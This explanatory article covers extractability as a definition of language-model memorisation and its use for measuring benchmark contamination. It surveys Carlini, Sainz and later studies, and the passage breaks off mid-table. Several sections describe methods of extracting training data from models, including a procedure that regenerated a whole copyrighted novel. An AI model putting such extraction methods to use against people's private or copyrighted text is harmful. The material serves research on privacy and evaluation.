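# Extractability as a definition of memorisation in language models, and its use to measure contamination of evaluation datasets

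## Why contamination is measured through a model's own output

Under the extractability criterion, a language model has memorised a piece of text if it produces the text exactly when given the words that preceded it in the training data. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (Sainz, Campos and colleagues, 2023) proposed applying this criterion to the tests used to score language models. If a model can reproduce a test, its score on that test may partly reflect recall. Researchers use this indirect method instead of searching the training data for the test, partly because of how training works and partly because outsiders can inspect little of the data.

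### Training, prompts and cutoffs

A large language model is a statistical model of text. It reads and writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and for any sequence of tokens it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Developers set these probabilities by running the model over a very large body of text, the training corpus, and adjusting its parameters so that the token that really follows gets a higher probability. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, give the quantity that training minimises. For a text of $n$ tokens, $w_1$ to $w_n$, it amounts to

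$$\text{loss} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{1}{p(w_i \mid w_{<i})}$$

where $p(w_i \mid w_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gave to token $w_i$ after reading all the tokens before it. A token that had probability 1 adds nothing to the sum. One that had probability 0.01 adds about 4.6, using natural logarithms. The sum falls when the model gets better at predicting text in general, and it also falls when the model comes to reproduce particular passages. Nothing in the formula separates the two.

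Language models are trained on enormous corpora. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six models, four of which were pre-trained on the same 22 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and other material. Developers usually follow pre-training with mid-training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set, and then post-training, which improves the model at particular kinds of work. Test items can enter the training data at any of these stages.

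To get text out of a finished model, a user supplies a prompt. The model produces one token, appends it to the prompt, produces the next, and so on. It can draw each token at random according to the probabilities, in which case the same prompt can give different outputs. Greedy decoding instead always takes the most probable next token, so the prompt fixes the output. The choice of method strongly affects tests of memorisation. If a model gives probability 0.9 to each successive token of a 50-token passage, random drawing will reproduce the whole passage about once in 200 attempts, while greedy decoding will reproduce it every time.

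A model's training cutoff is the date after which no text entered its training data. Tests published later should be safe from contamination, and searches of dated corpora support this. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, searched for the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. They found no close copies in two corpora with cutoffs in 2020 and 2022, but found close copies of three questions in a web crawl from January 2025. Text published after the cutoff may still include passages the model was trained on, because new publications quote old ones. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) uses books published after a model's cutoff as examples of text the model cannot have memorised. The researchers still had to remove passages that repeated older material, and a person checked each one.

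### Evaluation datasets and three types of contamination

An evaluation dataset, or benchmark, is a fixed set of test items for scoring models. An item might be a question with its answer, or one row of a table. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems, each item comes from a resolved issue in an open-source Python project. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its changes satisfy a set of hidden tests. People use the score to estimate how well the model will do on similar problems it has not seen, and the estimate is reliable only if the test items were also new to the model.

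Contamination is the presence of evaluation items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It can happen unintentionally, and *K2-Horizon* lists as sources web pages that quote benchmark items, synthetic data built from benchmark problems, and public datasets that happen to include test material. Sainz and colleagues add that it can happen after release, because researchers who test a commercial model send the company evaluation items in their prompts, and the company may later train on those prompts.

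Sainz and colleagues use "contamination" more broadly, for any breach of the control over data that an experiment requires, and distinguish three types.

- **Guideline contamination** occurs when the training data include the instructions written for the people who labelled the dataset. Use of the ACE05 dataset requires a licence, for instance, but its guidelines are public. A model trained on detailed guidelines has an advantage over one that was not, especially in zero-shot and few-shot tests, which give the model no worked examples or only a handful. No item need have leaked, so a search for items will not reveal this.
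- **Raw text contamination** occurs when the training data include the source text without the labels. MultiCoNER 2, a dataset for finding names in text, draws on Wikipedia and its links. Training on Wikipedia with the link markup intact gives a model information about where names begin and end, which is part of what the dataset tests. The score is suspect to that extent.
- **Annotation contamination** occurs when the labels themselves are in the training data. If they belong to the test portion, the experiment is worthless. If they belong to the portions meant for training or development, comparisons with other models developed on the same portions still hold, but claims of zero-shot or few-shot performance do not. OpenAI put parts of the training set of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, into GPT-4's training data, and Sainz and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's GSM8K results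 cannot count as zero-shot.

### Searching the training corpus

The direct way to find contamination is to search the corpus for word sequences that also occur in the benchmark. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, and most methods count how many of an item's n-grams turn up in the corpus. Xu and colleagues use characters instead. They cut each item into overlapping strings of 50 characters, starting a new string at every word, and compute the share of these strings $S$ that occur anywhere in the corpus:

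$$\eta = \frac{\text{number of strings in } S \text{ found in the corpus}}{\text{number of strings in } S}$$

An item is clean if η is below 20%, suspicious if it is at least 20% but below 80%, and dirty if it is 80% or more. If 27 of an item's 30 strings occur in the corpus, η is 90% and the item is dirty. By this rule, 27.7% of the items in a sample of MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, are dirty in DCLM-baseline, a public corpus of about 17 terabytes. For SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, the share is 40.1%.

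The percentage depends on the rule used. *CIDR* (2026), which describes a dataset of industrial source code, removes any file that shares a run of 13 tokens with a benchmark solution. This removed 907 of 404,720 files, and 380 of the 907 matched one benchmark task whose solution is a generic way of splitting up a list. Developers of large models have also used different rules. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, report that OpenAI counted a GPT-3 test item as contaminated if it shared one n-gram with the corpus, with n between 8 and 13 depending on the benchmark. For GPT-4, the company checked three random strings of 50 characters. For PaLM, Google set a threshold of 70% of an item's n-grams. Contamination percentages from different developers are therefore hard to compare.

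Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give an unusually full account of what a search involves. Olmo 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released all of the training data along with the search tool. The tool first builds an index of the n-grams in the benchmark items. It then samples n-grams from each training document at regular intervals. When one matches, the tool extends the match in both directions, tolerating a limited number of mismatches, and scores the overlap between the n-grams of the training passage, $U_t$, and those of the item, $U_e$:

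$$O = \frac{\sum_{x \in U_t \cap U_e} \text{idf}(x)}{\sum_{y \in U_e} \text{idf}(y)}$$

The idf weight is larger for rarer n-grams, so a shared run of unusual words counts for much more than a shared stock phrase. When an item has a question and an answer, the question normally contributes 75% of the score and the answer 25%. Short items need a closer match than long ones.

Searching the training data in this way requires the full text of the corpus, copies of every benchmark, and human judgement. The Olmo team tuned the scoring by reading many of the matches. An early version failed on one edition of SQuAD because of a preprocessing fault, and it mishandled DROP, a benchmark of short questions about passages. The team focused on the later stages of training and did not search all of the nearly six trillion pre-training tokens, citing evidence that models memorise most strongly near the end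 of training. Indexing the text also takes a lot of computing time. Xu and colleagues needed 50 days on one large machine to index 46 terabytes, and they estimated that indexing all of Common Crawl, the main public archive of the web, would take 1,200 machine-days.

*K2-Horizon* applies the same tool with matches of at least eight tokens and removes any document that scores 0.85 or higher. For the 18 benchmarks on which the team reports results, the search found 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents, and nearly 85% of the matches came from MMLU and its successor MMLU-Pro. The team acknowledges that the search will not find paraphrased or translated items. Xu and colleagues' exact search can miss an item because of a difference in capitalisation. A match is therefore good evidence of contamination, but finding no match is weaker evidence that there is none.

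### When the corpus is secret

For most prominent models, nobody outside the company can run such a search. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their models. The average was about 41 out of 100, and training data was among the areas where the companies disclosed least. None of the 13 adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. The problem extends to models that anyone can download. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba publish their models' parameters, which lets outsiders run the models but not search their training data, and the index rated all three companies as relatively opaque.

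Outsiders do have access to the model. Training makes a model more likely to generate passages from its corpus, sometimes to the point where it reproduces them. A model is very unlikely to produce a long, arbitrary passage word for word unless it was trained on it, so such output is evidence that it was. *No Memorization, No Detection* (2026) points out that statistical alternatives, such as checking whether a model assigns a test item a suspiciously high probability, need the model's output probabilities. Reading the output needs only a prompt. Sainz and colleagues used this approach on three models with CoNLL2003, a dataset for finding names in news text. Where the output was not a verbatim copy, a person had to judge whether it was close enough. To replace that judgement with a number, they suggested measuring the share of items that a model generates when shown the items just before them.

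OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an automated test in which GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per problem to try to get benchmark material out of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which were among the leading models of early 2026. GPT-5 could see the problem description and the correct fix, so a second model checked that it had not revealed too much. All three tested models reproduced fixes or details of the problem text for some items. Gemini 3 Flash gave the changed line of code and its exact line number when it was given little more than an item's identifier.

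The examples vary in strength. GPT-5.2 produced a two-line fix after a hint that named the condition the fix had to handle, and a competent programmer with that hint might have written much the same. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word, which is hard to do by guessing. But the comment was in the project's public code until the fix deleted it, so the quotation shows training on the project and not necessarily on the benchmark's solution. The exercise shows that contamination exists, but it does not give a rate comparable across models because GPT-5 changed its approach from turn to turn.

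### Exposure, memorisation and inflated scores

Discussions of contamination often conflate three claims: that an evaluation item was in the training data (exposure), that the model can reproduce the item (memorisation), and that the model's score is higher than it would have been had the item not been in the training data (inflation). Searching the training data can provide evidence of exposure, and prompting the model can provide evidence of memorisation, but detecting inflation requires comparing scores.

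The Olmo team ran mid-training twice on 100 billion tokens, once with the contaminated documents removed and once with them left in. Scores on DROP, SQuAD and the mathematics benchmark Minerva were noticeably lower without the contamination. GSM8K had leaked completely, yet the model trained on the contaminated data scored slightly lower on it. The developers of Marin, another open model, had seen the same effect and attributed it to the leaked copies being formatted differently from the test. Both Olmo versions scored close to zero on a set of LeetCode programming problems, so contamination did not noticeably inflate those scores. Some of the decline without contamination may come from losing legitimate training data, because the team had also removed material from the benchmarks' training portions, including more than 60,000 examples from DROP.

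Because training a model twice is expensive, Singh and colleagues work with finished models. Their estimated performance gain is the model's score on the whole benchmark minus its score on the items that a search marks as clean. A model that scores 70% overall and 66% on the clean items has an estimated gain of four percentage points. They acknowledge that this figure is a correlation. If the items that people copy around the web are also easier, the estimate will be positive even when the model gained nothing from them.

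A score can also be inflated without the model reciting a test item. To pass one SWE-bench Verified problem, a model must add a parameter with a particular name, which the problem description does not require. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django, the project in question, had gained a parameter of that name around version 4.1. This knowledge, which OpenAI traces to Django's release notes, gave the model an advantage even though it did not reproduce the item.

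A model may fail to reproduce a benchmark even if it was trained on it. Sainz and colleagues suggested that a model may gain nothing from training on a benchmark it has not memorised. If so, extraction would detect the contamination that affects scores, and the rest could be ignored. They called the idea speculation and asked for more research.

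## The definition of an extractable string and the experiments behind it

The criterion Sainz and colleagues proposed for benchmarks comes from privacy research. Companies train language models on text that includes names, phone numbers and email addresses, and researchers wanted to know how much of it a trained model would reproduce. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave the definition that the contamination test uses, and measured how the amount of extractable text changes with model size, the number of copies in the training data and prompt length.

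### The definition and its conditions

Let $f$ be a language model and $D$ its training data. A string $s$ is extractable from $f$ with $k$ tokens of context if there exists a string $p$ such that

$$|p| = k, \qquad p \,\|\, s \ \text{ occurs in } D, \qquad f(p) = s$$

Here $|p|$ is the length of $p$ in tokens, $p \,\|\, s$ is $p$ followed directly by $s$, and $f(p)$ is the text that the model produces from $p$ by greedy decoding. In words, $s$ directly follows some string of $k$ tokens in the training data, and the model produces exactly $s$ when prompted with that string.

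Carlini and colleagues give the example of training data that contain "My phone number is 555-6789". A tester prompts the model with the four words "My phone number is". If the model continues with "555-6789", the number is extractable with $k = 4$. If it continues with "555-6788", the test fails, even though only the last digit is wrong. The example counts words for simplicity, but in the experiments $k$ is the number of tokens.

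Because the definition includes the prefix length $k$, a string can be extractable with 450 tokens of context but not with 50. An extraction rate therefore means little without the prefix length.

The second condition limits the prompt to text that preceded $s$ in the training data. This excludes most prompts written to elicit a particular answer, but it allows prefixes that already contain the answer. Carlini and colleagues give several examples of strings memorised only by their smallest model, and one is a conference announcement that repeats in the source, cut off each time at "United Kingdo". The prefix contained the whole announcement, including the cut-off word, so the model could have copied the continuation from the prompt.

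The definition requires only that "there exists" a prefix that produces the string, and a string may occur in several places after different prefixes. A phone number might follow "My phone number is" on one web page and "Call the office on" on another, and it is extractable if either prefix produces it. In practice, researchers take each string from one place and try only the prefix they find there, so a string that fails the test might still be extractable with another prefix.

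Greedy decoding gives only one continuation for each prompt, so a string is either extractable from that prompt or not. Thousands of different numbers may follow "My phone number is" in a large corpus, but at most one seven-digit number is extractable from those four words alone.

Exact reproduction is also a strict requirement. Carlini and colleagues looked at strings that their largest model failed to reproduce even though they occur thousands of times in the training data. In many cases the output differed from the original only in characters that did not affect the meaning.

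### Why the researchers preferred it to other definitions

Carlini and colleagues considered several existing definitions of memorisation and rejected most of them because they take too much computation to apply. A training method is differentially private if removing any one example from the training data makes almost no difference to the resulting model. Measuring how far a method falls short of this can require training hundreds or thousands of models, which is impractical when each one is large. Differential privacy also offers little protection to text that occurs many times, since removing one copy leaves the others in place.

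Counterfactual memorisation also takes a lot of compute to measure. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) describes it as how much a model's predictions change depending on whether a particular example was in the training data. Measuring this requires training many models, some with the example and some without.

Exposure measures memorisation of canaries, unique strings that researchers plant in the training data. An attacker ranks candidate strings by the probability the model assigns them, and the rank of the true canary is the number of guesses the attacker would need (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*). Carlini and colleagues object that exposure requires thousands of generations per string and works only for strings made for the purpose.

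The fourth candidate, k-eidetic memorisation, comes from *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. It applies to a string that the model can produce and that appears in at most $k$ training examples. Here $k$ is a number of documents, not the length of a prompt. For GPT-2, the model they studied, a web page counts once however often it repeats the string. The measure identifies rare and possibly private text that a model emits without being shown any training data. It is less useful for measuring how much of a known text a model has retained.

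Testing for extractability requires one trained model and one generation per string. Unlike counterfactual memorisation, it includes no comparison with a model that never saw the text, so a string that any good model would guess counts as memorised. Carlini and colleagues controlled for this by running a second family of models on the same prompts.

### True prefixes and invented prompts

The 2020 work had already used the word "extractable", with a looser meaning. A string $s$ of $N$ tokens was extractable if some prefix $c$ made it the most probable continuation of that length:

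$$s = \underset{s' :\, |s'| = N}{\arg\max}\; f(s' \mid c)$$

where $f(s' \mid c)$ is the probability that the model gives to the whole string $s'$ after $c$. Finding the most probable string of any length is not feasible, so the researchers allowed greedy decoding or another ordinary method to stand in for it.

This version does not require $c$ to come from the training data, and Carlini and colleagues admitted in a footnote that this causes trouble. Many models will correctly repeat a sentence when told to, so any sentence can count as something the model "knows". Forbidding exact repetition would not solve the problem, because a tester could ask the model to put a sentence into lower case instead. Carlini and colleagues avoided such cases by using only short prefixes. The 2022 definition excludes most of them by requiring the prompt and the string to occur together in the training data.

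The two versions also suit different purposes. In 2020 the researchers acted as attackers without access to the training data of GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. They generated a large amount of text, picked out 1,800 samples they suspected were memorised, and confirmed with OpenAI that more than 600 were verbatim training text. This proved that the model had memorised some of its 40 gigabytes of training data, but gave almost no idea how much.

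Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, gave the two approaches separate names. A string is *discoverably* memorised if the model produces it from its true prefix. It is *extractably* memorised if an adversary without the training data can construct a prompt that produces it. The names are awkward because a string that is "extractable" under the 2022 definition is "discoverably memorised" under this one. Sainz and colleagues follow the 2022 usage. Someone who tests a model for contamination by a benchmark has a copy of the benchmark and can supply the text before each item.

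Nasr and colleagues treated the discoverable share as an upper bound on what attacks could recover, and the text attackers had already recovered as a lower bound. The two bounds were far apart. Earlier studies had found that many models reproduce roughly 1% of their training data when given about 50 tokens of the preceding text, while the attack on GPT-2 had confirmed only hundreds of strings. Nasr and colleagues concluded that most of the gap arose because earlier attacks had produced much more training text than anyone could verify by hand.

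"Upper bound" is a loose description, because a test that uses one prefix and greedy decoding can miss memorised text that a different prompt or decoding method would extract.

### The experiment on GPT-Neo

Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-Neo, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI with 125 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion and 6 billion parameters. The models were trained on the Pile, a public 825-gigabyte collection of text, so the researchers could take true prefixes from it. Because testing the whole Pile would have taken more than 30 years on one graphics processor, they used samples. They gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of each sequence and checked whether it produced those 50 exactly. Fifty tokens of this text average 127 characters, or about 25 words, which is longer than a typical English sentence.

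Most of their results come from a sample weighted towards repeated text. For each sequence length from 50 to 500 tokens, they sorted sequences into narrow bands by how many times each occurs in the Pile, and drew 1,000 from every band. For example, one band held sequences that occur 6 to 8 times, and another held sequences that occur 724 to 861 times. The sample contained about 50,000 sequences for each length and roughly 500,000 in all. A random sample of that size would have contained too little heavily repeated text to measure the effect of repetition.

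The weighting makes the percentages much higher than they would be for the whole corpus. Suppose a corpus holds a million different sequences that occur about 7 times each and a thousand that occur about 800 times each, and a model can reproduce 5% of the rarer sequences and 80% of the more common ones. A sample with a thousand of each would give an extraction rate of 42.5%, although the model can reproduce only about 5% of all the different sequences.

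Within the GPT-Neo family, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the extractable share of the weighted sample by 19 percentage points. The share rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size, so each doubling added nearly 6 points. To test whether larger models were simply better at guessing, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which OpenAI had trained on a different collection of web pages. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the sequences correctly, compared with 40% for the GPT-Neo model of similar size, and larger GPT-2 models did not do noticeably better. GPT-2's correct completions were mostly number sequences, common phrases and repetitions of the same few tokens.

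The difference between 40% and 6% is strong evidence of memorisation, though GPT-2 is not a perfect baseline. It was trained on web pages, while the Pile also contains books and a lot of source code. A model trained on the same mixture of text, but without the tested passages, might have completed more than 6% of them correctly.

**Repetition.** The extractable share also rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies in the training data, across bands from 2 to about 900 occurrences. Models did reproduce strings that occur only a few times, but rarely. With 150 tokens of context, the 2.7-billion-parameter model reproduced 53.6% of the sequences that occur 100 times.

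The largest model reproduced 33% of the weighted sample when given a 50-token prefix as context, and 65% when given 450 tokens. Carlini and colleagues call this the discoverability phenomenon, because some memorised text can be extracted only when the prompt is long enough. To check that the longer sequences were not simply easier, they held the prompt length fixed and found almost identical rates for sequences of different lengths.

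They also drew 100,000 sequences uniformly at random from the Pile, with lengths of 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 tokens. Given the first 950 tokens of a 1,000-token sequence, the 6-billion-parameter model produced the last 50 in 7% of cases. The 125-million-parameter model did so in 4% of cases, and the largest GPT-2 model in 2%. The researchers estimate from these results that at least 1% of the Pile is extractable from the largest GPT-Neo model but not from GPT-2. This estimate is comparable with other corpus-wide rates, unlike the 40% and 65% from the weighted sample.

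On the uniform sample, GPT-2 was nearly twice as accurate with 950 tokens of prefix as with 50, even though it had not been trained on the corpus the text came from. Some of the benefit of a long prompt must therefore come from making the continuation easier to predict.

### Other models and other ways of counting

Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment on other families of models and found that larger models again memorised more within each family, but the rates varied widely between families. T5 models learn to fill in words deleted from a text, so the researchers counted a sequence as memorised if the model restored all the missing tokens. The T5 model with 3 billion parameters did this for 3.5% of sequences that occur 100 times, far below the 53.6% for the similar-sized GPT-Neo. The OPT models learned from data that only partly overlapped with the Pile, and from which the developers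 had removed duplicates. An OPT model with 66 billion parameters reproduced a smaller fraction of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model, even though the OPT model was more than 500 times larger. The researchers could not tell whether careful preparation of the data or the change in its contents was responsible.

The number of copies is also an imperfect guide. T5 was more likely to reproduce sequences that occur 138 to 158 times than those that occur 159 to 196 times. Most sequences in the less frequent group were mainly blank space, which is easy to predict.

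Removing duplicates from the training data reduces memorisation. Of the strings repeated fewer than 35 times in the original data, a model trained without exact duplicates reproduced 1.2%, while a model trained on the full data reproduced 3.6%. Removing duplicates did not help with strings repeated more than about 100 times, probably because some copies had escaped the filter. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* reports a larger effect from another study, in which models trained on the original data generated ten times as much memorised text as models trained on deduplicated data. It also reports that models whose tokenisers have larger vocabularies memorise significantly more sequences.

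The decoding method made little difference in the 2022 experiments. Beam search keeps many candidate continuations at each step and returns the one with the highest overall probability. With 100 candidates, it raised the extraction rate by just under 2 percentage points on average and by 5.6 at most.

The rule for what counted as a match had a much larger effect. The same prefix can appear in several places in the corpus with different continuations, and the standard test counts it as a failure if the model produces a continuation from elsewhere in the corpus. When Carlini and colleagues accepted any output that appeared anywhere in the Pile together with its prompt, the extraction rate for sequences with 100 copies rose from 15.8% to 32.6%. They kept the stricter rule for their main results because searching the whole corpus for every output took too much computing time.

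### Partial matches and repeated attempts

A yes-or-no test gives the same result for an output that is wrong from the start and for one that is wrong only at the end. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, therefore also compute a memorisation score, the share of positions at which the model's output has the same token as the true text:

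$$\text{score}(M, N) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left(S_{M+i} = G_{M+i}\right)$$

$M$ and $N$ are the lengths of the prefix and suffix, and $S$ and $G$ are the true and generated sequences. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the two tokens match and 0 otherwise. In one of their illustrations, the true text is "Jane Doe and she lives in the United States." and the model generates "John Doe and he lives in the United Kingdom." Seven of the ten tokens match, counting the full stop, so the score is 0.7. A score of 1 means the string is extractable.

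The score compares position by position, so it can be harsh. In another illustration, the model writes "on trial for tax" correctly but one place too late, and gets no credit for those words. A high score can also come from ordinary grammar. In the Jane Doe sentence, the model gets the person's name wrong but still has seven matches and scores 0.7.

Biderman and colleagues used prefixes and suffixes of 32 tokens on Pythia, a later EleutherAI family of models trained on the Pile. They found a large spike in scores at exactly 1, which means perfect reproduction. They had expected scores to become steadily rarer towards 1, as they would if a model had a constant chance of getting each further token right. The spike gives some support to treating exact reproduction as a distinct event.

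They also tested whether a small model can show which strings a larger one will memorise. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model reproduced 95.6% of the sequences that the 70-million-parameter model reproduced, but these were only 19.7% of all the sequences that the larger model reproduced. Even the 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced only 79.5% of the larger model's sequences. A small model's failure to reproduce a text is therefore poor evidence that a larger model with the same training data would also fail.

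Greedy decoding also fails to detect a different kind of near miss, in which the model gives the true text a high probability but ranks another token first at a single step. Hayes and colleagues found an example in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. The true token was the most probable one for the first 36 tokens of a 50-token suffix, but only the second most probable at the next position. Greedy decoding chose the other token there, and the rest of the output diverged from the training text. When each token was instead sampled from the 40 most probable, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole suffix.

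Their alternative, $(n, p)$-discoverable extraction, takes repeated attempts into account. Let $p_z$ be the probability that the model produces the exact suffix in one attempt, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The probability of failing $n$ times in a row is $(1 - p_z)^n$. A string is $(n, p)$-discoverably extractable if

$$1 - (1 - p_z)^n \ge p$$

that is, if $n$ attempts give at least a probability $p$ of producing it once. For the suffix with $p_z = 0.162$, four attempts give a 51% chance of success and fourteen give 92%. The string is therefore $(14, 0.9)$-discoverably extractable, although the greedy test marks it as not extractable at all.

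The calculation takes no more compute than a greedy test. The researchers run the model once over the true text, read off the probability of each token and multiply these probabilities together. A tester who sees only the model's output would have to make the attempts one by one.

In tests on 10,000 Enron emails from the Pile, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of suffixes from the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia and 3.07% from the 12-billion-parameter version. With unlimited attempts, the rates reached 9.04% and 16.07%. With few attempts, the greedy rate can overstate what a user would extract. For the smaller model, a user who wanted an even chance of extracting each string would need more than 17 attempts to match the greedy rate. The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison between models. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia had a higher greedy rate than the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo,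 but when Hayes and colleagues held $p$ the same for both, GPT-Neo had the higher rate at every number of attempts.

### Larger models and whole books

The largest GPT-Neo model had 6 billion parameters. Later experiments suggest that much larger models need fewer repetitions to memorise a text. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) inserted passages from Project Gutenberg books into training data at different frequencies. Verbatim memorisation began at about 32 exposures in a 3-billion-parameter model and at 16 in one with 8 billion. The paper suggests that a 70-billion-parameter model might need only two or three exposures, though this extrapolates well beyond the model sizes tested.

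*Democratizing AI* (2025) reports results for models of that size, from an experiment that continued training existing models on a set of Wikipedia pages. Models with 1 to 13 billion parameters memorised fewer than 1% of 200 documents on average, even after six passes. Two of Meta's 70-billion-parameter models, from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, memorised 47% and 67% after six passes. Models of this size memorised roughly 5% of documents after a single pass. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had already memorised more than 10% of a control set before the experiment began. It then memorised new documents more slowly than the 70-billion-parameter models, which the researchers attributed to training settings that did not suit its size.

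In these experiments the documents came at the end of training, which probably raised the rates. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted chosen passages up to 256 times each into the pre-training data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and found that a model can forget a passage if it does not appear again later in training. They also found that the same number of copies led to less memorisation in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion, so memorisation depends on how frequent a text is relative to the rest of the corpus.

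Averages over a corpus can hide complete memorisation of particular works. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers are known to have used. At every tenth character of each book, they took 50 tokens as the prefix and computed $p_z$ for the next 50, counting the suffix as extracted if $p_z$ was at least 0.1%. They then calculated each book's coverage, the share of its characters inside at least one extracted suffix. Most characters fall inside a dozen or more overlapping suffixes and count as covered if any one of these is extracted, so coverage tends to be higher than the share of suffixes extracted.

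The extraction rate of Llama 3.1 70B was only about 0.6% for randomly chosen sequences from Books3, but its coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96%, and it had memorised effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. When the researchers required a probability of at least 50%, coverage of *Harry Potter* was still 43%. Coverage of the novel *Sandman Slim* was below 0.4% at every threshold they compared from 1% to 50%, and most models had memorised little of most of the 200 books. The average rate for a corpus is therefore a poor guide to how much of any one text in it, such as a benchmark, a model has memorised.

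Longer prefixes increased coverage greatly for some books and only slightly for others. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with a 50-token prefix to nearly 80% with an 800-token one. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, prefixes of about 50 tokens worked best for models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, while the 8-billion-parameter model did about equally well with longer ones. The benefit of longer prompts that Carlini and colleagues found therefore does not hold for every model.

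Cooper and colleagues then tried to make Llama 3.1 70B generate the whole of *Harry Potter* from the words "Mr. and Mrs. D". They used beam search with eight candidates and generated 50 tokens at a time. Once the text reached 3,000 tokens, they dropped the oldest tokens, so eventually the prompt consisted entirely of the model's own output. The model tended to stop at the ends of chapters, and the researchers inserted the next chapter heading whenever it did. The output was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. They describe this as an extreme case.

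Even a probabilistic test misses text that a model reproduces with small changes. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, also count suffixes within five edits of the true one, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. There are far too many such suffixes to check them all. The researchers use a form of beam search to find the most probable ones and add up their probabilities, which gives a figure that can be too low but not too high. They applied the method to 10,000 Wikipedia sequences from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, a predecessor of Olmo 3, with prefixes and suffixes of 50 tokens:

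| Decoding | Exact match | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probabilistic, $p_z \ge 0.1\%$ | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The strictest test found less than a quarter of the sequences that the most permissive one found, and the gap grew with model size. For Llama 2 and *The Great Gatsby*, the number of sequences extractable within five edits rose from 240 at 7 billion parameters to 535 at 13 billion and 4,324 at 70 billion. In the largest model, 1,606 of these would have failed the exact test even with repeated attempts. Typical differences included spacing around dashes, spelling and punctuation, perhaps because the model was trained on more than one edition of the novel.

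The strict greedy test is still in use. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) applies it to Pythia with prefixes and suffixes of 32 tokens, but questions whether such a strict rule is a robust definition of memorisation. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* proposes a revision that adds a comparison with text the model cannot have seen and requires that the string be almost certain to appear within a realistic number of attempts.

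## Applying the definition to an evaluation dataset

Carlini and colleagues took their prompts from GPT-Neo's training data, but someone checking a commercial model usually has only the benchmark and a way to prompt the model. Sainz and colleagues adapted the definition to this situation in a few sentences of their position paper.

### The adapted definition

Let $d$ be an evaluation dataset whose items stand in a fixed order, $s_1$ to $s_N$, and let $m$ be a language model. Item $s_i$ is extractable from $d$ and $m$ with $k$ items of context if

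$$m(s_{i-k}, \ldots, s_{i-1}) = s_i$$

In words, the model generates the item from a prompt that consists of the $k$ items immediately before it. The contamination ratio, which Sainz and colleagues call the degree of contamination, is the number of extractable items divided by the number of items in the dataset:

$$C_k(m, d) = \frac{\left|\{\, i : m(s_{i-k}, \ldots, s_{i-1}) = s_i \,\}\right|}{N}$$

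The preprint's wording contains some slips. It has the model generate $s$ "when prompting model m with s", but the prompt should be $x$, which the same sentence has just introduced as the name for the preceding items. It also gives the degree of contamination of "model s for dataset s", which should be model $m$ and dataset $d$. A tester who followed the first wording literally would show the model the item and then check whether the model repeated it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, researchers told an instruction-following version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 from elsewhere. It repeated both kinds equally often, so such a test gives no information about the training data.

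The preprint also leaves some doubt about whether $k$ is fixed. It calls an item extractable if "there exists" a sequence of $k$ preceding items that produces it. If $k$ is fixed, a given file has only one such sequence for each item, so "there exists" adds nothing. If the tester may instead try several values of $k$ and count a success at any of them, the ratio can rise but not fall with each value tried. Fixing $k$ makes ratios comparable, which is why the formula above has $k$ as a subscript.

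Sainz and colleagues offered the definition as an "initial step" towards automatic measurement and reported no ratios. In their conference poster, they left out the ratio, listed several detection methods that other researchers had published in the meantime, and called for a common framework for comparing contamination. Anyone computing the ratio therefore has to settle many details, each of which can change the result.

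### How it differs from the original

| | Carlini and colleagues | Sainz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the model must produce | A string (50 tokens in the main experiments) | One item, of whatever length |
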